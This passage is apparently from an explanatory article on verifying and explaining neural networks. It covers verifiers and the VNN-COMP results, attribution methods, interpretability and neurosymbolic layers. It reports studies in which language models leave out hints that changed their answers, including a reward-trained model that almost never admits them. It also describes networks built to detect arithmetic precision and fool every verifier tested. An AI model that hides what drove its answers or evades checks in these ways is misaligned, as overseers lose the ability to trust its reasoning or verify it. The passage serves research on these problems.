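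Real networks have many layers, but attackers can find harmful changes with the same calculus that training uses, applied to the pixels instead of the weights. An attack that fails may have missed an adversarial example. Verifiers try to prove that none exists.

Most of them target local robustness. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) defines a network f as robust around an input x* if f(x) = f(x*) for every input x at a distance of at most ε from x*. Verifiers often measure distance as the largest change in any single brightness value, so an ε of 1/255 lets every value move by one level.

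A robust answer can be wrong, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. A proof of robustness also covers only one picture and slightly altered versions of it, so a new picture needs a new proof.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

Many networks use a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, both between 0 and 1:

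y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)

We want to prove that y is never negative. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest possible values through the network. The sum a + b lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the highest second term from the lowest first term gives y ≥ 0 − 1 = −1, which is too weak to prove the claim.

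The bound is too low because it combines two situations that can't occur together. The first term is 0 only if a and b are both 0, and the second is 1 only if a is 1.

Straight-line bounds preserve some of this connection. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Substituting a − b for z gives y ≥ (a + b) − (a − b + 1)/2 = (a + 3b − 1)/2, which is at least −1/2. This bound is better, but still not enough.

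We can finish the proof by splitting it into two cases:

- If a − b is zero or more, the second ReLU changes nothing, so y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b.
- If a − b is negative, the second ReLU gives zero, so y = a + b.

Neither 2b nor a + b can be negative, so the proof is complete. This method is called branch-and-bound. A verifier calculates a bound, splits the problem if the bound is too weak, and repeats this for each part until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

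Whether a proof finishes can depend on what the verifier splits. If it split the inputs into smaller squares and used only interval bounds, it would never finish this proof, because the bound for the square at a = b = 0 with sides of length s is −s, which is negative however small the square is.

### Why can splitting take so long?

In the example, only the second ReLU needed a split, because a + b can't be negative. If n ReLUs can go either way, there may be 2^n combinations to check, or about a billion when n is 30. Good bounds let the verifier rule out many combinations at once, but nobody knows how to guarantee this for every network.

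In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it among a large group of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Verification is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle whose variables are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). For example, the rule "p or q or not r" fails only if r is 1 and both p and q are 0, and ReLU(r − p − q) equals 1 in that case and 0 in all others. A network can add up such terms to count the broken rules, and use more ReLUs to reject inputs that aren't exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle has no solution if the count never reaches zero, so a verifier that was fast on every network would solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

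This result concerns the worst case. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four tools solved all 100 of the competition's puzzles of this kind, which had up to 100 variables each. The difficulty also depends on how a network is written. Another set of problems came from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs that can be either active or inactive across the inputs being checked.

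### How does randomized smoothing avoid the search?

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't much change how often each label comes up.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the exact limit in 2019. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, no change shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter that label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the brightness values.

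The program has to estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p is above 99.7%. With σ at 0.25, on a scale where full brightness is 1, the vote is then safe against changes of length up to 0.25 × 2.75, or about 0.69. A change of that length, spread evenly over 150,528 values, moves each by less than half a level.

The method only has to run the network, so it works for networks far too large for branch-and-bound. However, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, each answer takes many runs, and the noise can make the network less accurate. The verification tool NNV includes a similar option, based on conformal prediction, that handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

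### What can verification tools do today?

The competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often about 100 seconds. A verifier earns points if it proves the property or finds a counterexample, and loses 15 times as many for a wrong answer.

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also won in 2025, with 2,575 solved problems. The problems changed between the two years, so these totals don't measure progress.

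The 94% applies only to the problems chosen, not to neural networks in general. The teams that enter tools vote on which problems to include, and nearly a third of those in 2026 involved tiny sentence classifiers. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits, solved 46%. The following table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets. Parameters are a network's weights and other adjustable numbers.

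| Task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Images in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet-16, image classification | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

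Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but proofs remain difficult. One such network labelled 84% of test images correctly, and the verification tool α,β-CROWN could prove that the labels for 66% were correct and robust to changes of 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Across six networks and 60,000 images, the tool ran out of time on 5%, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

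The tools also gave conflicting results. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check, so the judges accept it unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. Those proofs may have been correct, but the judges counted ten of ACT's results on other problems as incorrect.

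Eight of the 13 tools had at least one result marked incorrect, including α,β-CROWN, which had one. Agate had 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that another program can check. Until then, users have to trust the verifier's code, whether a person or a model wrote it.

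### How far is this from frontier models?

VGGNet-16, the largest network in the table, dates from 2014. DeepSeek-V3, an open language model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models.

Size alone is a poor guide to whether a network can be verified, because α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16 but failed on many of the small transformers. Transformers, which include language models, use attention, and its multiplications and softmax are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformers in the table have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible, and they label only about 60% of test images correctly.

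### Can rounding break a proof?

Many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, so they don't cover the differences that arise when computers round them. Common 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to search for inputs that break a verifier's robustness claims about an already trained network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. A sum like the one above could serve as the switch. These networks misled every verifier tested, including methods that allow for rounding in the verifier's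 own calculations. This is a risk for anyone who downloads a network from a stranger, although ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a switch by accident.

Rounding affected the competition too. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another, so they scored the results twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that fell short of breaking the property by up to a millionth. With the tolerance, NNV's incorrect results rose from 0 to 19 and PyRAT's from 0 to 2. In 2026, the organisers stopped counting near misses against tools that claimed a proof.

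Mistakes in the verifier's code can do more damage. One fast way to certify robustness uses the network's Lipschitz constant L, which means that no score can change by more than L times the distance the input moves. If the top score leads by m, the label cannot change within a distance of m/(2L). With a lead of 1 and an L of 2, that distance is 0.25. A program that wrongly calculates L as 1 will report 0.5 instead.

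*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that a common way to estimate L approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too low. Methods that approach L from above avoid this. The paper also describes work by Tobler and colleagues, who found serious flaws in an earlier certifier, GloRo, while writing their own and formally verifying its code. In one demonstration, GloRo's code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, yet an even larger share of the digits had adversarial examples within the certified distance.

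### Where do exact specifications exist?

People can write useful specifications when a network's inputs are measured quantities. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. The version that researchers verify has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and produces five scores for advice such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property is roughly that if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards us, the advice must not be "clear of conflict". Engineers can specify this property by writing "straight ahead" and "towards us" as ranges of numbers.

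There are ten such properties and 186 combinations of property and network. Early verifiers took from seconds to days on each combination, and never finished some. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a time limit of under two minutes per combination. They found counterexamples in 47 cases, so the networks don't always behave as intended. These counterexamples are useful to engineers because random tests could easily miss them.

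Even a proof covers only the advice for one moment. Whether the aircraft miss each other also depends on the pilots, the physics of flight and all the later advice. Some verifiers can analyse a network together with the machine it controls. In one set of 80 problems about the stability of a small drone, α,β-CROWN produced 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But the problems' designers had replaced the drone's physics with another network that approximates it, so the proofs depend on that approximation.

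Another good case is a network that predicts where a record is stored in a database. The specification is that the prediction is never wrong by more than a stated amount. If it holds, the database can find the record by searching a short stretch around the prediction.

### Why can't we specify "contains a pedestrian"?

No one can write a similar specification for a network that detects pedestrians. The specification would have to state, in terms of brightness values, which pictures contain a person, including people who are sitting, carrying umbrellas or half hidden behind a van. Xie and colleagues make this point about stop signs. If we could write such a definition, we could use it as the detector and wouldn't need machine learning.

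Local robustness avoids this problem because a person supplies the correct label for one picture, and the proof only has to show that the network gives the same label to nearby pictures. This works for very small changes. One set of problems covers a camera that shifts or turns indoors, with movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but a robot's camera moves much further than these distances and angles.

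It is even harder to write a formula for whether a sentence is true. Whether "This patient is not allergic to penicillin" is true depends on the patient, and a formula about a model's inputs and outputs doesn't include the patient. A designer could compare the sentence with a medical record instead, but the record may be wrong. Statements about mathematics and code are an important exception because programs can check many of them. Small changes are also harder to define for text than for pictures, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning.

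The sentence classifiers in the competition show what people can verify instead. One recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers reworded each sentence without changing its meaning, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and had the verifiers try to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 39% of the boxes and found counterexamples in the other 61%. The proofs cover only the small classifiers, and another rewording might fall outside the box. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence.

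### Can another network supply the specification?

Xie and colleagues propose training a second network to recognise the concept that nobody can define. If f controls a car and g detects stop signs, the specification is that if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate". Ordinary verifiers can work on this because it is a precise statement about two networks. Xie and colleagues call the approach neuro-symbolic verification, because the specification combines logic with learned parts, and they tested it on traffic signs and handwritten digits.

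Some problems in the competition use a related idea, in which one network generates images and the verifier checks another network's output on them. In one set, the first network takes a distance and generates an image of a road with a car that far ahead, and the second estimates the distance from the image. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. These proofs cover only scenes the first network can generate, which may differ from what a real camera records.

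A proof of the stop-sign rule likewise depends on g. Suppose g misses 2% of real stop signs, and f ignores half of those. A verifier could prove the rule for every possible picture even though the car would drive past one real stop sign in a hundred. Conversely, if g mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, the verifier will report a fault in f when f correctly drives on.

Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different design, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators could supply such networks as reference standards. Using different data and designs should help, but the two networks may still make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. For example, if both networks miss a sign covered in snow, the proof will not reveal the error.

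## Can a neural network's output be explained faithfully?

A proof can establish that a network obeys a rule without revealing why it gave a particular answer. People often want the reason too, for instance when a bank refuses them a loan. A plausible explanation may not be faithful. To test this, we usually have to change something and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

Suppose a bank's model approves anyone who owns a home, and anyone who has both a job and a guarantor. It approves an applicant who has a guarantor but no job, because she owns a home. "She has a guarantor" would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation, since the model would approve her without a guarantor too.

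### Scoring each part of the input

Feature attribution methods give each part of the input, such as a pixel or a fact about an applicant, a score for its contribution to the output. Three common methods work as follows:

- A saliency map uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. For the formula 3a + 2b, the scores of a and b are 3 and 2.
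- LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Copies close to the original count for more. The weights in the sum are the scores.
- SHAP reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the expected output.

To calculate SHAP scores for the applicant, suppose that all eight combinations of the three facts are equally common. The model approves five of them, or 62.5%. If we first reveal that she owns a home, her chance of approval rises to 100%, a gain of 37.5 points. If we first reveal that she has no job, it falls to 50%, and revealing her home then adds 50 points. A fact's SHAP score is the average change it makes over all six orders in which the facts can be revealed. Her home scores 41.7 points, her lack of a job −8.3 and her guarantor 4.2. Before rounding, the scores add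 up to 37.5, the difference between 62.5% and 100%.

The guarantor has a positive score because guarantors help some applicants. Someone who reads the score as a reason for this decision will be misled, since neither the job nor the guarantor affects the decision for an applicant who owns a home.

### Do saliency maps depend on the network?

A saliency map that highlights the bird in a picture of a bird looks convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and made new maps. In the other, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that reflects what a network has learned should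 change in both tests.

Maps made from the plain gradient changed when weights were randomised, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients from a late layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while it calculates the gradient, stayed the same however many weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and needs no training. In maps from integrated gradients, people could still make out the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

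*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task. When each picture contained two objects and the label depended on only one of them, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks. A map can also depend on the weights, and so pass the test, yet highlight the wrong pixels.

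### Different models can have the same scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for a chosen baseline, such as a black picture or the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

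Suppose two models use only a person's income to estimate the chance that a bank will approve a loan. Both estimate 20% at the baseline income of zero and 60% at $50,000. Completeness requires that income get a score of 40 points in both cases. But around $50,000, the first model's estimate rises with income and the second's falls. Someone who earns $50,000 can't tell from the score whether earning more would raise the estimate.

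The theorem applies to any rule that uses the score to choose between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. The rule's chances of being right on the worst-case model of each kind add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, as an income of zero does here. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough that a model's behaviour near the example barely restricts its behaviour further away. Networks of moderate size meet this second assumption, but linear models don't, and SHAP works properly on linear models.

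This worst-case result doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output depended on the feature at all. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

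*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which holds even for very simple functions if their features are correlated, and suggests scoring groups of features instead of single ones. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. For example, the person who earns $50,000 could enter $55,000 and see how the output changes. This takes more computing than producing a single set of scores, but it answers the question directly.

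### Do models mention what influenced them?

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes their results and applies the same method to more models. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that favors one option, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

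Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint, including users' opinions and information hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. A model rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning.

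Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate. This difference suggests that details of the test matter a great deal. Three automatic ways of judging whether a model had acknowledged the hint gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, even on identical transcripts.

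A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

These tests can also misjudge individual cases. A model may mention the hint but omit another influence. It may also switch to B by chance, since repeated runs can differ. In that case, reasoning that leaves out the hint could be faithful.

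Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young also describes, cut short Claude models' reasoning or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the models changed their answers. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning didn't determine it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied considerably from task to task.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such influences significantly more often than ordinary models. Incomplete reasoning can still help people catch misbehaviour. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, that is good evidence that something is wrong, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that everything is fine.

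### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers its layers calculate as it processes a prompt. Circuit tracing breaks these into patterns that people can often label, such as "Texas" or "capital city", and calculates how strongly each pattern contributed to later ones. The result is a diagram of the steps from prompt to output. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that their diagrams gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

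*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in one layer's activations would affect the model's chance of producing each token, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. For a particular prompt, it lists words that the activations make the model more likely to say.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that represented "spider" with the part for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. This is much stronger evidence than a readout alone, because it shows that the model used the information to get its answer.

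Across 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, the swap produced the expected answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also located the hidden concepts by a second method and split each representation into the part that the lens captures and the rest. In these prompts, the captured part accounted for most of the effect on the answer. Swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the captured part fixed.

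The lens captures much less of what the model does elsewhere. The part of the activations it describes never accounted for more than 10% of their variance. A small part of the activations can have a large effect, so this doesn't mean that 90% of behaviour is unexplained. But when the researchers removed the ten strongest directions the lens found at each position, over a wide range of layers, the model failed almost all the questions with a hidden step. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative, so the lens reveals little about how the model does those tasks.

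A word in the readout may also have no effect on the output. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish". Swapping this for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in, but when it was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. An auditor who took the word "Spanish" in the readout to explain the continuation would be wrong.

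Several descriptions can fit the same activations equally well. On a flat plane, we can reach the point one step right and one step up with a single diagonal arrow, or with one arrow to the right and another up. The lens has more arrows than the activations have dimensions, so the same ambiguity arises on a much larger scale. The researchers prefer descriptions that use few arrows, usually 25 at most, and they acknowledge that this limit is somewhat arbitrary. Swaps can rule out descriptions that predict the wrong effect, but more than one description may remain.

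The paper doesn't claim that monitoring these words would reveal every harmful plan. The lens names only concepts that fit into a single token, and some of its readouts make no sense to people. Outsiders can't repeat the main experiments on Claude without access to its weights, but they can apply the method to open models. The blog post *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one.

### Reasons that are enough by themselves

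A stricter kind of explanation from logic is the sufficient reason, a set of facts about the input that guarantees the output whatever the other facts are, and that loses this guarantee if any fact is removed. The bank's model is f = x₁ or (x₂ and x₃), where x₁ stands for owning a home, x₂ for having a job and x₃ for having a guarantor. The applicant's input is (1, 0, 1), so she has a home and a guarantor but no job. Owning a home is a sufficient reason for her approval. The other two facts together are not, because the model would reject her if she didn't own a home.

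A program can find a sufficient reason by fixing all the facts and then freeing them one at a time. If freeing a fact could change the output, the program fixes it again. For this applicant, it has to keep x₁ fixed but can free x₂ and x₃.

A decision can have more than one exact reason. Suppose another applicant has a home, a job and a guarantor. If the program tries to free the home first, it returns the job and the guarantor together as the reason, but if it tries the job first, it returns the home alone. Both reasons are correct, so a bank that reports only one gives an incomplete explanation.

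With three yes-or-no facts, there are at most eight cases to check. For a photograph, the program would have to attempt a separate proof for every brightness value, and each proof could be as hard as the verification problems that today's tools can't solve. Finding the smallest possible reason is even harder.

A sufficient reason may also be of little use because the program may have to fix most of the picture. The pixels left free can take any values, including ones that form another object. Limiting them to small changes makes the proofs easier, but the reason then holds only for those changes. Sufficient reasons are therefore most practical for small models with meaningful inputs, such as decision trees.

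### Should we use simpler models instead?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining opaque models and use models that are understandable from the start. She reasoned that an explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, we could use the explanation instead. Wherever the two differ, the explanation is wrong about the model.

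Rudin also disputed the belief that understandable models must be less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A short list of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Anyone can read such a list, check it for mistakes and object to a rule.

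This argument is strong when the inputs are a few meaningful facts, but weaker for photographs and language, where nobody has found a short list of rules nearly as accurate as a large network. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with training examples, but a network still computes which parts are similar.

Her argument about perfect explanations is also too broad, because it holds only for a simple model meant to imitate a complex one on every input. A sufficient reason identifies only the facts that guarantee one output, so it can be exactly true even though it leaves out most of the model.

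People may miss a model's mistakes even when they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at spotting its large errors, perhaps because they had more information to deal with. So if a simple model is meant to help people catch errors, we need to test whether it does.

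### Does judging reliability require an explanation?

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, calls interpretability a precondition for assessing the reliability of any model. In a later version, Scorzato softens this to a precondition for a "plausible assessment". Scorzato argues that every estimate of future errors depends on assumptions, including that future data will resemble the test data. Scientists usually state where a theory applies in terms of things people can measure. Users of a neural network often don't know which features it relies on, so they can't state the limits of a test result in the same way.

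He requires people to know only the assumptions that determine the results, not to follow every calculation, because requiring that would rule out most of modern science. He makes an exception for systems whose outputs people check independently, such as a network that suggests new materials for a laboratory to test.

Medicine provides a counterexample to the claim that trust requires an explanation. Trials showed that lithium helps prevent relapses in bipolar disorder, although researchers still don't know exactly how it works. The philosopher Alex John London used cases like this in 2019 to argue that trust in medical AI should rest on careful tests of its accuracy, even when nobody can explain its outputs.

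A neural network's reliability can sometimes be measured without explaining how it works. Testing a network that adds 8-bit numbers on every possible pair establishes its error rate without any account of its weights. Conformal prediction makes no assumptions about how a network works, and counting a car's crashes per mile doesn't require an explanation of its decisions. All these methods do rely on assumptions about the inputs and the conditions of use.

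Scorzato's argument is more convincing about conditions nobody has tested. Doctors know that the kidneys remove lithium from the body, so they check a patient's kidneys before prescribing it. This knowledge only partly explains the drug, but it helps doctors identify patients for whom a standard dose could be dangerous.

Explanations of neural networks can help in the same way. Suppose a network detects pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising a mark that one hospital prints on pictures of its sickest patients. It could do very well on thousands of new X-rays from that hospital and badly everywhere else. Once an explanation reveals the mark's role, engineers can cover the mark and see whether the diagnoses change. Without an explanation, they could have run that test only if they had thought of the mark themselves.

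## What does each way of adding symbolic components guarantee?

It is easier to prove things about written rules than about a network's weights, so adding rules to a network could provide both learning and guarantees. The guarantee depends on how engineers add the rules. Some neurosymbolic systems can never break a stated rule, while others only break it less often.

### Adding a rule to the training loss

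Suppose a network labels photographs, and we want it to respect the rule that every cat is an animal. For one photograph, it gives "cat" a probability of 90% and "animal" 70%. If we drew the two labels independently with these probabilities, we would get "cat" without "animal" 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the time, and the labels would satisfy the rule the other 73%.

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adds a term called the semantic loss to the ordinary loss. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of satisfying the rule, here −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If training raises "animal" to 99%, the semantic loss falls to about 0.01. The training program multiplies it by a factor that the engineers choose, and adjusts the weights as usual. Since the semantic loss doesn't depend on the correct labels, the network can also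 learn from unlabelled photographs.

Training with a semantic loss produces an ordinary network, and nothing checks the rule once training is over. In one test, the network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a four-by-four grid with some connections missing. Without the semantic loss, it classified 86% of the individual connections correctly, but only 7% of its outputs formed a path between the two points. With the semantic loss, 70% did. When the task was to rank four kinds of sushi by a person's taste, the share of outputs that were valid rankings rose from 3% to 55%. The remaining 30% of outputs in the path test and 45% in the ranking test still broke a rule that the engineers had written down in full. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) adapts the method to models that produce one token at a time, and it also claims only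 that outputs become more consistent with the rule.

To guarantee that a rule holds, the system has to apply it to every output. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) replaces the network's last layer with one that sets the probability of any combination of labels that breaks the rule to zero, then rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. In the example, "cat" without "animal" drops from 27% to zero, and "cat" with "animal" rises from 63% to 86%. This works for any input, so the network can't label even a photograph of a bus "cat" without also labelling it "animal".

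The guarantee assumes that someone has stated the rule correctly and that software can convert it into a form compact enough to calculate with. Xu and colleagues note that this conversion is hard for some rules. The guarantee also ensures only that outputs obey the rule, so they can still be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on maps from the game Warcraft II, where the network had to find the easiest route to travel from one corner to the opposite one. All of its outputs were valid routes, compared with 61% for a network trained with the semantic loss, but only 78% exactly matched the easiest route. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) extends this kind of layer to rules about continuous quantities.

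A layer that enforces a rule can make a property hold by construction, but a penalty in the loss can't. People sometimes call both methods "knowledge injection", which hides this difference. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies, recommends knowledge injection when a property must hold by construction, which is good advice for layers that enforce a rule but not for loss penalties.

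### Feeding a network's readings into a logic program

A logic program is a set of if-then rules that a computer applies to known facts. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019), a neural network supplies the facts, each with a probability. One example program adds two handwritten digits using the rule that if the first image shows N₁ and the second shows N₂, the sum is N₁ + N₂.

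Suppose the network assigns the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8, and the second a probability of 0.8 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 6. The program multiplies the probabilities for each combination of digits.

| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 13 |
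| 8 | 6 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 14 |

If several combinations give the same sum, the program adds their probabilities. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, the first image is a 0 with probability 0.8 or a 1 with probability 0.1, and the second is a 0 with probability 0.2 or a 1 with probability 0.6. The sum is therefore 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.

These probabilities change smoothly when the network's outputs change, so the whole system can learn from examples that give only the sum. If the correct sum in the table is 13, a small rise in the probability of an 8 raises the probability of 13 by 0.8 times as much. The training program can use this to adjust the weights, although nobody has told it which digits the images show. (Training on sums alone can also teach the network wrong readings that happen to give the right sums.)

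The rule works for any two digits, and programmers can extend it to longer numbers without retraining the network. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) contrasts this with the semantic loss, whose rules are written in propositional logic and concern a fixed list of true-or-false statements.

The program guarantees that the addition is exact, but the probability of 0.72 depends on two assumptions. One is that the network's probabilities are accurate. If the first image is a 3 in only 60% of the cases where the network assigns that a probability of 90%, the correct probability is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

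The other assumption is that the two readings are independent. Suppose the scanner sometimes blurs the ink, which closes gaps and makes a 3 look like an 8 and a 5 look like a 6. A blur that affects one digit probably affects the other too. With the same 0.9 and 0.8 for the separate digits, the probability that the sum is 14 could be anywhere from zero to 0.10, which is five times the 0.02 that the program calculates. The probability of the most likely sum, 8, varies less, from 0.70 to 0.80. This may not matter to a user who mainly wants the best answer, but it could badly mislead someone who relies on the program to estimate the risk of a rare combination.

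The calculation can also be too slow, because 20 digits with two possible readings each have about a million combinations. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) presents a similar language that can save time by approximating. By default it keeps only the most likely way of reaching each answer, which would turn the 0.50 in the example from Manhaeve and colleagues into 0.48. Another setting takes the smallest probability in each combination instead of multiplying. It would give the four sums in the table 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2. Li and colleagues say that such numbers aren't true probabilities.

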